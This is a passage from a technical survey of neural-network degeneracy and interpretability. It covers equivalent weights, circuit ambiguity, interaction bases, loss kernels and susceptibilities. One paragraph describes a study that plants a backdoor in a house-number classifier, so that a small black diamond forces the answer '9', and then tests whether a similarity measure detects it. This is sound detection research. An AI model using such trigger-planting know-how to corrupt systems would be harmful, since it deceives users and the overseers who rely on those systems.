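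ρ stays the same under the changes of basis that RoPE allows inside a head, rotations of the stream, and rescalings of either matrix. Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion weights, heads with a low ρ tended to be stronger induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were always among the 7% to 30% of heads with the lowest ρ. This fits what induction heads do, because matching a token's content does not require knowing how far away it is.

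A low ρ is not enough to identify an induction head. ρ measures how much a head's scores could depend on position, not how much they do on real text. It ignores the value and output matrices and does not apply to models without RoPE. It is also not fully invariant, since adding the same constant to all of a query's scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but can change ρ. Bento expects weight decay to limit this effect in practice.

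#### Tensor similarity

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) goes further by changing the architecture. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input instead of applying a function like ReLU, and the attention layers multiply two sets of scores instead of using softmax. Such a network computes a polynomial, so two of them compute the same function exactly when their polynomials have the same coefficients.

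One neuron can compute x₁x₂ directly, and two neurons can compute it as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The weights differ, but the second formula expands to x₁x₂. Tensor similarity compares the polynomials' coefficients, so it is 1 for these two networks. It is the cosine of the angle between the two polynomials, weighted to match how well their outputs agree on random Gaussian inputs. The measure equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, whatever the weights are. It can be computed layer by layer without writing out all the coefficients, whose number grows very quickly with depth.

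Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers, then added a backdoor by training it to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. They saved copies of the network before and after adding the backdoor and measured how much more similar the copies were within each group than between groups. A larger gap means that a similarity measure separates the groups more clearly.

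| Measure | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but it requires knowing about the diamond in advance, whereas tensor similarity needs no images. Tensor similarity also showed when digit recognisers forgot a digit, how a network trained on modular addition reorganised, and how a two-layer language model developed during training.

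The method's main limitation is that it does not work for standard transformers, because they can't be written as polynomials. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that no measure for such networks can be independent of the data, unaffected by symmetries and practical to compute at the same time. They also found it easier to show that a function had changed than to find which parts of the network caused the change. And a measure that ignores every difference between equivalent weights gives the same result whether a network multiplies two inputs directly or subtracts two squares, although a mechanistic explanation might need to distinguish them.

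### Two different answers can both pass

A claim about the function must pass the test, but passing does not make it right or useful. A method that returned the number 7 for every network would pass. After balancing, Kim's method always removed the same heads from both networks in a pair, but Kim warns that removing those heads can still harm accuracy.

Two reasonable methods can also disagree even when neither is affected by rewriting the weights. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1, and each method divides the credit for that rise between the inputs. Integrated gradients, their own method, raises both inputs together in a straight line and adds up the effect of each along the way. Since x₁ is always the smaller one, it gets all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method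 raises the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second input does, so each input gets half. Both methods use only the function, so rewriting the weights without changing the function cannot change either answer. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one over the other.

The same thing happens inside a network. Elhage and colleagues looked for heads that copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. One way to detect copying is to check whether the eigenvalues of the value–output table are positive. These are the factors by which the table stretches the combinations of tokens that it maps to multiples of themselves. Another is to check whether the entries on the diagonal are positive, since these give each token's effect on itself. By the eigenvalue measure, 10 of the 12 heads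 in their one-layer model copied, and the diagonal measure pointed the same way. But the two can disagree. For a vocabulary of two tokens, take the table

| | Effect of token 1 | Effect of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On token 1 | −1 | −3 |
| On token 2 | 2 | 4 |

The table's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the head copies by the first measure. But attending to token 1 makes token 1 less likely, so by the second measure the head copies only token 2. Both measures use this table, which is the same for all the equivalent weights considered here.

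The two-neuron network has the same problem. We can describe it as a pair of detectors or as an absolute value plus a copy. Both descriptions remain correct if we swap or rescale the neurons, so we cannot choose between them by rewriting the weights.

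## Does degeneracy make the mechanism of one trained network ambiguous?

Equivalent weights can seem to prove that a trained network has no definite mechanism. The argument goes like this:

1. Many settings of the weights compute the same function as the trained network.
2. Some of these settings compute it by different mechanisms.
3. So the function does not determine the mechanism.

Both premises can be true, as in the two ReLU networks whose bends came from opposite layers. But the conclusion is only about the function, and we can also inspect a trained network's weights. Similarly, if two programs sort the same list by different methods, we can tell them apart by reading their source code, even though their output is identical.

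The argument needs one more premise to apply to a particular trained network. One possible premise is that researchers have evidence only about behaviour, for instance because a company lets them query a model but not see its weights. They then cannot tell which of the possible mechanisms the network has. Another is that several descriptions fit the network's own weights equally well. The mechanism would then be ambiguous even to researchers who could see the weights, and even if no other weights computed the same function.

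### Three networks that compute 5·ReLU(x)

Take a network with two neurons, one of which doubles its input:

y = 1·ReLU(2x) + 3·ReLU(x)

When x is positive, the neurons contribute 2x and 3x, and when x is negative they contribute nothing, so the network computes 5·ReLU(x). Changing the output weights from (1, 3) to (0, 5) or (2.5, 0) gives the same function. At x = 1:

| Output weights | First neuron adds | Second neuron adds | First neuron's share | Output without the first neuron |
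|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 40% | 3 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| (2.5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Any pair of the form (a, 5 − 2a) works, so the first neuron's share can be any number. With (10, −15) it is 400%, and the second neuron cancels the excess. The function therefore doesn't determine how much the first neuron contributes, although each network has an exact share.

Recording the hidden neurons does not reveal the share either. All three networks have the same input weights, so the activations at x = 1 are always 2 and 1. A researcher has to read the output weights or remove a neuron and see what changes.

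Permuting the neurons of the first network doesn't change their shares of the output, so the neuron that doubles its input still contributes 40%. Rescaling a neuron also preserves its share, because its contribution to the output stays the same. Going from (1, 3) to (0, 5) does change the shares, so only this kind of freedom can support the second premise.

### How much can hidden layers differ?

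Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every minimum-error solution for a linear network with one hidden layer, which computes W₂W₁x. These solutions are all the pairs of matrices W₁ and W₂ whose product fits the training data as well as any linear function can.

For example, suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network has to reproduce them. If both matrices are the identity, the hidden vectors equal the inputs, and their dot product is 0. Now take

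W₁ = [1 1; 0 1] and W₂ = [1 −1; 0 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose dot product is 1, but W₂ undoes the change and the outputs stay the same. Someone who examines the hidden layers would call the two inputs unrelated in one network and similar in the other. The table of dot products for all pairs of inputs is the representational similarity matrix, which neuroscientists and AI researchers use to compare brains and networks.

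The hidden layer can also carry information that the task does not need, as long as the second matrix ignores or cancels it. Braun and colleagues used this freedom on a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, finding a minimum-error solution whose hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant when plotted.

They divide the solutions by what else a solution minimises besides the error:

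| Solutions | Also minimise | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of the product W₂W₁ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | The size of the hidden activations and of W₂ | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | The size of W₁ and W₂ | Unique |

In the last two rows the training data alone determine the matrix, although the hidden vectors themselves can still rotate together.

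The researchers then let the weights wander at random among solutions and applied standard methods of analysis. A linear decoder trained on the hidden layer at the start soon failed, although the network's function had not changed. They also used linear regression to test how well one network's hidden layer predicts another's. Researchers often treat accurate prediction as a sign of similar processing, but here it depended mainly on the types of solution compared, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Correlations between similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably for least-squares solutions. They stayed constant for the two minimum-norm types, but networks of different minimum-norm types matched imperfectly even when they computed the same function.

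Requiring a network to tolerate noise in its weights reduces this freedom, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs or perform well on new data does not. Least-squares solutions cope best with input noise, and their hidden layers can be nearly arbitrary. The expected damage from weight noise grows with the squared size of the hidden activations plus that of W₂. In the example above, this sum is 2 + 2 = 4 for the identity matrices and 3 + 3 = 6 for the alternative. Only the minimum-representation-norm solutions make it as small as possible. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure towards robustness to weight noise could explain why separate networks, and perhaps brains, often develop similar representations.

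They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. By adjusting its weights, they turned the table of hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set, though the exact outputs may have changed. In a stricter test, they duplicated neurons, rescaled them, and added neurons with no output weights. This left the function exactly the same, but the similarity matrix no longer reflected the task.

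Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, explain that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the known function-preserving changes affect the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. With enough extra neurons, auxiliary features, which are not essential to the function, can dominate the similarity matrix. For ten test inputs in general position, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to bring the matrix's correlation with any reference matrix as close to 1 or −1 as we like, whatever function the network computes.

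Choosing the smallest weights removes this freedom and, under stated conditions, gives a unique similarity matrix, but it can leave the shares of duplicate neurons undetermined. For 5·ReLU(x), the squared weights must add up to at least 10. Two neurons with input and output weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) reach this minimum and contribute 20% and 80% of the output. Two neurons whose four weights are all √2.5 also reach it, but contribute 50% each. Both networks have the same similarity matrix, and so the same hidden-layer geometry.

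### Thirty recurrent networks with the same accuracy

The elephants show what is possible, but not what training produces. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each to read six binary digits and report, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

To find out which units held the running answer, the researchers used an interchange intervention. A network reads three digits, and a second copy reads three other digits, the donor sequence. The researchers copy the activations of some hidden units from the donor run into the original run, and the network then reads three more digits. If it answers as though it had read the donor sequence, the copied units held the running answer. There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of digits and 64 sets of units, so the researchers could calculate the success rate of every set exactly.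 They defined the circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time.

| Circuit size | Networks |
|---|---|
| 2 units | 10 |
| 3 units | 19 |
| 4 units | 1 |

Perfect accuracy therefore did not determine how many units carried the answer, even in networks with the same design and task. This result is weaker than the first premise requires, because equally accurate networks can assign different probabilities to their answers. Circuit size also depends on the 90% threshold. In one network, the best set of three units crossed the threshold during training, and the circuit size dropped from 4 to 3 while accuracy stayed at 100%. So a difference of one unit can reflect a slight change in success rates rather than a new algorithm.

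The same method gave different sizes for language models completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random seeds, needed two. With a threshold of 95%, some of those five also needed three.

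### Do the weights settle the mechanism?

One reply to the argument from degeneracy is that other weights that compute the same function are irrelevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network, together with a distribution of inputs, as a complete causal model. Its variables are the activations, and its computation graph specifies which variables depend on which. Any well-defined question about an intervention, such as what the network would output if we set one activation to 3, therefore has a single answer. On this view, degeneracy is a problem only for people who infer mechanisms from behaviour.

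The recurrent networks support this. Their behaviour did not determine the circuit size, but exhaustive testing did for each network. He and colleagues also report that every pair of systems they built to look identical under one experiment differed under another recording or intervention.

Their results also show that partial access may not be enough. In one set of five-unit networks, only three units were recorded, and the recordings, however long, depended only on the product of the two hidden units' reliability scores. Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, since both products are 0.32. Setting one of the hidden units by hand once distinguishes the two cases. In a model with public weights, every unit can be recorded, but there are too many possible prompts to try them all, so claims about its circuits rest on samples. He and colleagues designed tests for such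 claims, with a fixed limit on the risk of a false claim, and confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in models of up to 7.6 billion weights. For instance, recalling the capital of a country took exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion weights and exactly three in the models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion.

The weights determine the answers to these questions, but someone has to choose the questions first. He and colleagues chose attention heads as the parts, copying between prompts as the test, and 90% as the threshold. The weights also determine what every intervention would do, but a full list of those effects would be far more complicated than the network, so nobody would want all of it in an explanation.

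### Is the mechanism only what equivalent weights share?

A different view is that details such as the first neuron's 40% share are not part of the mechanism. If training had ended at (0, 5) instead of (1, 3), the network would have given the same output on every input. Adam and colleagues argue that properties specific to one weight setting may be arbitrary, so they study the whole set of low-loss weights around a trained network. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a description that stays the same when the weights move along degenerate directions. They conjecture that a full description of this kind would need only as many parameters as the network's effective parameter count. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues designed tensor similarity to ignore where in a network a mechanism is located.

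Equivalent weights share some internal structure. Theiss and colleagues prove that every ReLU network related to a given one by the changes they list has at least one neuron for each essential feature. For 5·ReLU(x), each such network must have a neuron that switches on or off at x = 0, however much that neuron contributes to the output. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a similar result for final layers. Under certain conditions, if two models behave identically, an invertible matrix and a constant shift turn one model's final-layer activations into the other's.

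How much the equivalent weights share depends on which ones we include. If we include every network that computes the function, however it is built, they may share little beyond the function itself. For the two ReLU networks with opposite layers, even the order in which they compute their intermediate quantities would not count as part of the mechanism. So anyone who holds this view has to list the changes that count as harmless. Reordering neurons and changing the basis inside a head are easy to accept. Moving all the work from one neuron to another is harder to accept, because the difference matters to anyone who modifies the network. Removing the first neuron reduces the output from 5 to 3 in one network, leaves it at 5 in another, and reduces it to 0 in the third.

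Someone who thinks the weights settle the mechanism would also accept every number in that table. The disagreement is about whether an explanation should include the shares, and the answer may depend on the explanation's purpose. Pruning the network requires knowing the shares, but working out what any network with this function must detect does not.

### Can one network have several good descriptions?

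Both of these views assume that there is one right description. Méloux and colleagues, who found many circuits and algorithms that fit one small XOR network perfectly, question this assumption. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network, having several may do no harm. Méloux and colleagues add that people who want an explanation to give them a sense of understanding may still need a unique one. They also note that choosing the simplest candidate would not single one out in their experiments.

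Redundancy inside a network is a common source of rival circuits. Suppose we want to explain only why the output of 1·ReLU(2x) + 3·ReLU(x) exceeds 1 at x = 1. The first neuron alone gives 2 and the second alone gives 3, so either one is a sufficient circuit. With output weights (0, 5), only the second neuron suffices, and with (2.5, 0), only the first does. All three networks compute the same function, so the number of rival circuits depends on each network's own weights and is not caused by the existence of equivalent networks.

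*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that such rival circuits exist more generally. A large network has so many possible subsets of connections that some with little overlap must produce almost the same result, just as 5 + 3 and 4 + 3 + 1 both make 8. If the model scores its answer clearly above the alternatives, the small difference between these results does not change the answer, and each subset counts as a faithful circuit.

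But two sufficient circuits can be part of one mechanism. In the network with weights (1, 3), each neuron is sufficient, and a fuller account would say that both contribute and either is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions to resolve it. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where many predictive models fit the same data, and for which it recommends restricting the candidate explanations.

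Experiments on language models give evidence for both answers. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model must continue a token sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. They drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixed control sample. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

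The circuits for different word-frequency bands contained different connections, as though the models handled rare and common words separately. But connections found for only one band also helped on the others, and in the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also returned different circuits that did the same job. The search removes connections one at a time, so when several can replace one another, a small difference in the input can decide which ones remain. When the researchers trained small transformers to use separate groups of components for two rules, the test correctly found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. It could still miss very small effects, and it did not cover specialisation inside single components.

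*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found the opposite for its own circuits. It varied the choices an analyst could reasonably make, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* suggests that ambiguity depends on the input. It tested every subset of the kind of neuron groups that researchers report as the cause of an answer. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The margin argument alone would suggest the reverse, since a larger margin leaves more room for substitutes, but it concerns connections across a whole network rather than subsets of one group of neurons.

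### Comparing descriptions by the networks that implement them

If a network can have several interpretations and an interpretation can fit several networks, comparing one interpretation with one network can't show whether two interpretations differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes comparing the sets of networks that implement each interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since real networks rarely match an interpretation exactly, the paper also defines a distance between the two sets, which is the largest distance from any network in either set to the nearest network in the other.

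For example, all three networks, with output weights (1, 3), (0, 5) and (2.5, 0), fit the description "the network computes 5·ReLU(x)", but only the first fits "the first neuron supplies 40% of 5·ReLU(x)". The second description is more detailed, but it doesn't conflict with the first, because every network that fits the second also fits the first.

Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so the paper estimates equivalence with a score called congruity. It creates variants of two models by altering components that play no part in the task, which should leave each model's interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether each model's hidden layers resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. Resemblance is measured by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is 0 if a model always resembles its own variant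 more, and 1 if it does so only half the time, because the comparison then can't tell the models apart.

The researchers first tested the method on a task with known answers. They built six transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first, and two counted to find duplicates. They made 100 variants of each. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting transformers and 0.01 between the sorting and counting transformers. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for the sentence-completion task with the two names. On that task, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against particular GPT-2 models.

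Researchers must know which components are irrelevant before they can make variants, and they usually learn this by finding a circuit. If several circuits fit, the variants depend on which one they chose. The linear comparison may be another weakness, because Braun and colleagues found that how well one hidden layer linearly predicts another mostly reflects the type of solution rather than the function.

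The result also depends on how an interpretation's variables are allowed to correspond to a network's activations. If any correspondence is allowed, every network that computes the function implements every algorithm for it. If the interpretation is the network itself and each variable has to match its own activation, every weight setting has a separate interpretation. Rules between these extremes can give different answers for the earlier network 3·ReLU(2x) + 4·ReLU(−x), which can be described as a pair of detectors or as |x| and x. The sum of the detectors' values is |x| and their difference is x, so if a variable can be a linear mixture of neurons, the two descriptions are equivalent, and every network that implements one implements the other. If each variable has to be a single neuron, the network implements only the pair of detectors.

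## Can internal structure be read from the degeneracy itself?

How a network's parts work together determines which weight changes cancel out. In the two-neuron network, doubling neuron A's input weight and halving its output weight leaves the output unchanged, because the signal passes through both weights in turn. No change to neuron B can make up for a change to neuron A, because the two never fire on the same input. Someone who knew only which combined changes leave the output unchanged could infer that the network has two separate parts.

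Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, generalize this idea into a hypothesis they call structural Bayesianism. Some changes to a program never affect its output, and others cancel one another. Both kinds affect the shape of the loss around the program, so that shape should carry information about how the program works. The local learning coefficient depends on the same shape, so Bayesian learning can give different probabilities to two programs with identical outputs. If the hypothesis is right, degeneracy would provide evidence about the mechanism, even though it also makes the mechanism harder to find.

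### A program with thirty ways to go wrong

Murfet and Troiani worked this out for Turing machines, simple model computers whose inner workings are fully known. A Turing machine reads a tape one symbol at a time, and its rules determine what it writes, where it moves and which state it enters next. A universal Turing machine can run any other by reading that machine's rules from a second tape. To get a continuous parameter space, they let the universal machine misread each entry in the rules with some probability. An ordinary program is a point in this space where every probability of misreading is zero.

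One of their programs accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters, with 30 possible kinds of misreading. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of kind i produces a wrong answer on string x. The curvature is then

½ · ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over x of gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x)

where wᵢ measures how likely misreading i is, and H is a polynomial with the same zero-curvature directions as the loss.

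For 24 of the 30 kinds, gᵢ is zero on every string. For three of the other six, gᵢ is nonzero only on the string BA, where the program should read the B, move right, read the A and accept. The three errors are staying on the B, moving left, and not accepting on reading the A. They affect the same part of the computation, so their counts are proportional (2, 1 and 1 on BA, 0 elsewhere), and together they add one curved direction instead of three. With the other three kinds, that makes four curved directions out of 30.

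The result also depends on the universal machine. The machine could contain a shortcut that recognises part of a program and looks up its output instead of running it. Misreadings inside that part would have no effect, so the loss would not reflect its structure. Murfet and Troiani therefore do not claim that a program has one correct geometry, and they doubt that it should have one. A neural network leaves less room for choice, because its architecture fixes what each weight does. But researchers still choose which weight changes to consider and how large to make them.

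### The interaction basis

In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues used degeneracy to choose coordinates for a network's layers. Two of their three sources of degeneracy, linearly dependent activations and linearly dependent gradients, leave a layer with more neurons than it needs. Suppose a layer has three activations, the second is always twice the first, and the next layer uses only the sum of the first and the third. The first dependency reduces the three quantities to two, and the second reduces those two to their sum, so a description of the layer needs one quantity instead of three.

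Their interaction basis removes both kinds of surplus in four steps, starting from the last layer and working backwards:

1. Find the principal components of the layer's activations and drop those that hardly vary.
2. Rescale the remaining ones so that they all vary equally.
3. Calculate how strongly later quantities respond to each remaining direction on each input, and drop the directions that get no response.
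4. Rotate the axes to line up with the strongest responses, and scale each axis by the strength of its response.

The procedure returns the same basis, usually up to the signs of its axes, even if someone mixes a layer's coordinates with any invertible matrix and adjusts the neighbouring weights. When the step from one layer to the next is linear, each quantity in the new basis affects only one quantity in the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether the basis also separates interactions as well as possible in nonlinear networks. The procedure does not use their third source of degeneracy, neurons that fire on the same inputs.

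They also offer a heuristic argument that degeneracy favours modular networks. At the crossing point of w₁²w₂², where both weights are zero, either weight can change without changing the loss, but moving one blocks the other. This cannot happen between modules that share no variables, so moving along a free direction in one leaves the free directions in the other open. The argument leaves out the weights between modules, and they accept that the lowest-loss solutions might still not be modular.

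In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that takes less computation and accounts only for the next layer's response. They compared it with plain principal components by measuring how many interactions between neighbouring layers each basis needed to preserve the network's performance.

| Network | Interaction basis compared with principal components |
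|---|---|
| Five transformers that add modulo 113 | Fewer interactions across attention in all five, but across the MLP in only three |
| Five small image classifiers (CIFAR-10) | Fewer interactions in every layer of every network |
| TinyStories-1M, a very small language model | Fewer interactions in the attention and MLP layers |
| GPT-2 small | A slight and noisy advantage, with directions no easier to interpret |

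In the image classifiers, the method found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, a distinction that principal components spread over several directions. On GPT-2 small, the researchers could clearly interpret only four directions, all of which tracked a token's position in the text. They concluded that the method in its current form does not suit large language models.

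One possible reason is the initial assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If language models pack more features than that into a layer, no choice of axes can give each feature its own axis. Whatever the reason, the experiments show that the interaction basis gives nearly the same answer for many equivalent weights, but that this consistency did not make the answer meaningful.

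### Which inputs rely on the same weights?

Adam and colleagues use the weights around a trained network to compare inputs instead of choosing coordinates. They sample nearby low-loss weights, as in LLC estimation, and for each sample they record the loss on every input separately. Their loss kernel is the covariance of two inputs' losses across the samples:

K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w))

A high kernel value means that the same weight changes raise the loss on both inputs. If only the output weights of the two-neuron network vary, by a for neuron A and b for neuron B, and the loss is the squared change in output, then the loss is 4a² at x = 1, 16a² at x = 2 and 4b² at x = −2. The first two losses are proportional, so their correlation is 1, and neither is correlated with the third. The kernel therefore groups the inputs by the neuron that handles them.

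They first tried this on a small transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. If two tasks depend on disjoint sets of weights, and the loss is the sum of a separate part for each task, the covariance between tasks should be zero. Among 10,000 inputs, the covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. A visualisation showed one cluster for each task and a small third one for division problems with the answer 0. This fits the theory, but the researchers did not know the network's mechanisms well enough to confirm that the two tasks used separate ones. The tasks also used different vocabularies, so the weights that encode the symbols would already tend to separate the tasks.

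They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The kernel's structure resembled WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its labels. Animals separated from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and animals divided further into groups such as dogs, primates and birds. An untrained network showed no such structure, and during training the broad divisions appeared before the fine ones. The kernel can show which images a network treats alike, but researchers have to connect the losses to particular weights to find out where in the network this happens.

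### How parts respond to a change in the data

Susceptibilities make this connection. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed the term from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. Here the influence is a small change in the data. Suppose we add slightly more of input x to the dataset. The distribution of low-loss weights shifts, and each component of the network, such as an attention head, becomes more or less tightly constrained. The susceptibility of component C to input x is the rate of this change, and it can be calculated without changing the data:

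χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_x − L)

Here φ_C is the rise in average loss when only C's weights change, ℓ_x is the loss on x, and L is the average loss.

In the two-neuron network with the data 1 and −2, changing neuron A's output weight by a raises the loss by 4a² at x = 1 and leaves it unchanged at x = −2, so the average loss rises by 2a². The covariance formula gives neuron A a negative susceptibility to 1 and a positive one to −2. These signs make sense because more copies of x = 1 constrain the weight more tightly, while more copies of x = −2 reduce the share of the data that constrains it.

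Baker and colleagues read a negative value as a sign that the component supports a prediction, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses one. But the values are relative to the average input, so a positive one can also mean that the component is irrelevant. Neuron A, for example, gets a positive value at −2 although it is off there and suppresses nothing.

#### Automata with known structure

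In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) tested susceptibilities on programs whose structure they could check. They studied 38,019 finite automata, which are Turing machines that only read and move right. On a finite set of test strings, all of them accept exactly those that contain an A or a 0. For each automaton, they built a table with a row for each string and a column for each component of its rules.

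In some of the automata, the starting state determines the answer, so accepted and rejected strings pass through separate groups of states. In others, the intermediate states determine it, so both kinds of string visit the same states. Snikkers and colleagues proved that if the paths are separate, two blocks of the table have rank at most 2, meaning that every row in a block is a weighted sum of the same two patterns. One block pairs accepted strings with states on the reject side, and the other pairs rejected strings with states on the accept side.

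The theorem lets us infer a property of the table from an automaton's structure. The reverse inference also worked in the automata they tested, because only those with separate paths had states that could be divided so that both blocks had such a low rank. A second theorem concerns symmetry. If swapping A with 0 and B with 1 leaves an automaton's rules unchanged, perhaps after swapping some states too, then the matching swap of rows and columns leaves its table unchanged. They also constructed a small example in which an error shows up in the susceptibilities but not in the Hessian.

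The loss around each of these automata shows whether it keeps the paths separate, which its outputs cannot show because the automata all give the same answers on every test string. This supports Murfet and Troiani's hypothesis. The researchers had an important advantage over those studying language models, because the columns of the table already correspond to the automaton's rules and states, so they did not have to discover its parts.

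#### Small language models

Baker and colleagues treated attention heads as the parts of a language model. They studied a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer, no MLPs and about three million weights, and calculated each head's susceptibility to tokens sampled from many kinds of text. The first principal component held 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The smaller components distinguished heads with different roles, and one paired repeated sequences in the text with the induction circuit's heads, which continue such sequences. The susceptibilities correlated very little with the change in loss after removing a head. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that susceptibilities add new information, but it also means that ablation does not independently support the individual values.

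Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, and 780,000 tokens in context. They found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities. One cluster contained the exponent 2 in expressions such as `a ** 2`, and another contained the endings of contractions such as "I'm" and "I've". Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used for emphasis. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, had found in a larger Pythia model. The clusters also stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

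However, their theory makes it hard to read a mechanism from a cluster. They break each token's susceptibility into patterns in the data, such as "a capitalised word follows a full stop", and the model's response to each pattern. How strongly a token follows each pattern depends only on the data. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons will therefore have similar susceptibilities in any model that responds to those patterns, whatever method it uses to predict them. So a cluster is good evidence that a model has learned a pattern, but weak evidence of how it predicts that pattern. We would expect clusters to agree across model sizes if all these models learned the same patterns from the same text.

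Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, provide a more demanding test by reversing the calculation. They choose the response they want and solve for the change in the data that should produce it. In the three-million-weight design, upweighting the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit made the circuit form earlier, and downweighting them delayed or prevented it.

They also trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using training data that two algorithms fit perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest correctly, and the other only checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets, so it would accept ")(". Changing the data to raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other shifted the share of models that learned each algorithm. This shift was a prediction that could have failed, so it is better evidence than a cluster that looks meaningful. The prediction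 relies on the hypothesis that ordinary training favours the same solutions as Bayesian learning. The two algorithms also give different answers on new strings, so the experiment does not compare two mechanisms for the same function.

### A test at a billion weights

Ji and colleagues compared the geometry of Pythia-1B with a circuit for predicting the next closing bracket in a nested sequence. They had identified the circuit separately, using only ablations and other interventions, and assigned 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs to its five stages. They then measured the loss around each component, keeping only weight changes that preserved the model's predictions, and repeated the main measurements at 154 points in training.

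Each LLC estimate was calculated twice from the same sampled weights, once with the true loss and once with its quadratic approximation, to test whether the LLC adds anything to ordinary curvature. The part not explained by curvature was typically 0.032% of the estimate, so within the region where the model's behavior is preserved, the LLC estimate was in effect a count of sufficiently curved directions. Samplers that move further from the model's weights do pick up something beyond curvature. Most of it was a trend shared by the whole model, but it also tracked when the model learned to represent the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, which none of the local measures did. However, these samplers also change the model's predictions.

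There was some agreement with interventions, but it was limited. Here, a component's effect is the change in the model's predictions when the component is removed, and its curvature is the total curvature over all directions in its weights.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LLC estimate and effect, at the end of training | 0.64 |
| The same, for brackets in natural text | 0.16 |
| Changes during training: curvature and the component's own effect | 0.51 |
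| Changes during training: curvature and the typical effect across the model | 0.50 |
| Changes during training: curvature and a random other component's effect | 0.26 |

The third and fourth rows are nearly equal, which suggests that the curvature mostly followed the model's overall development rather than each component's role. A simpler measure, how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down, followed the individual roles much better. Changes in this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's effect, and once Ji and colleagues accounted for the measure, the curvature added almost no information. But scaling an output down slightly is a small step towards removing it, so this measure is more like a gentle ablation than a reading of degeneracy.

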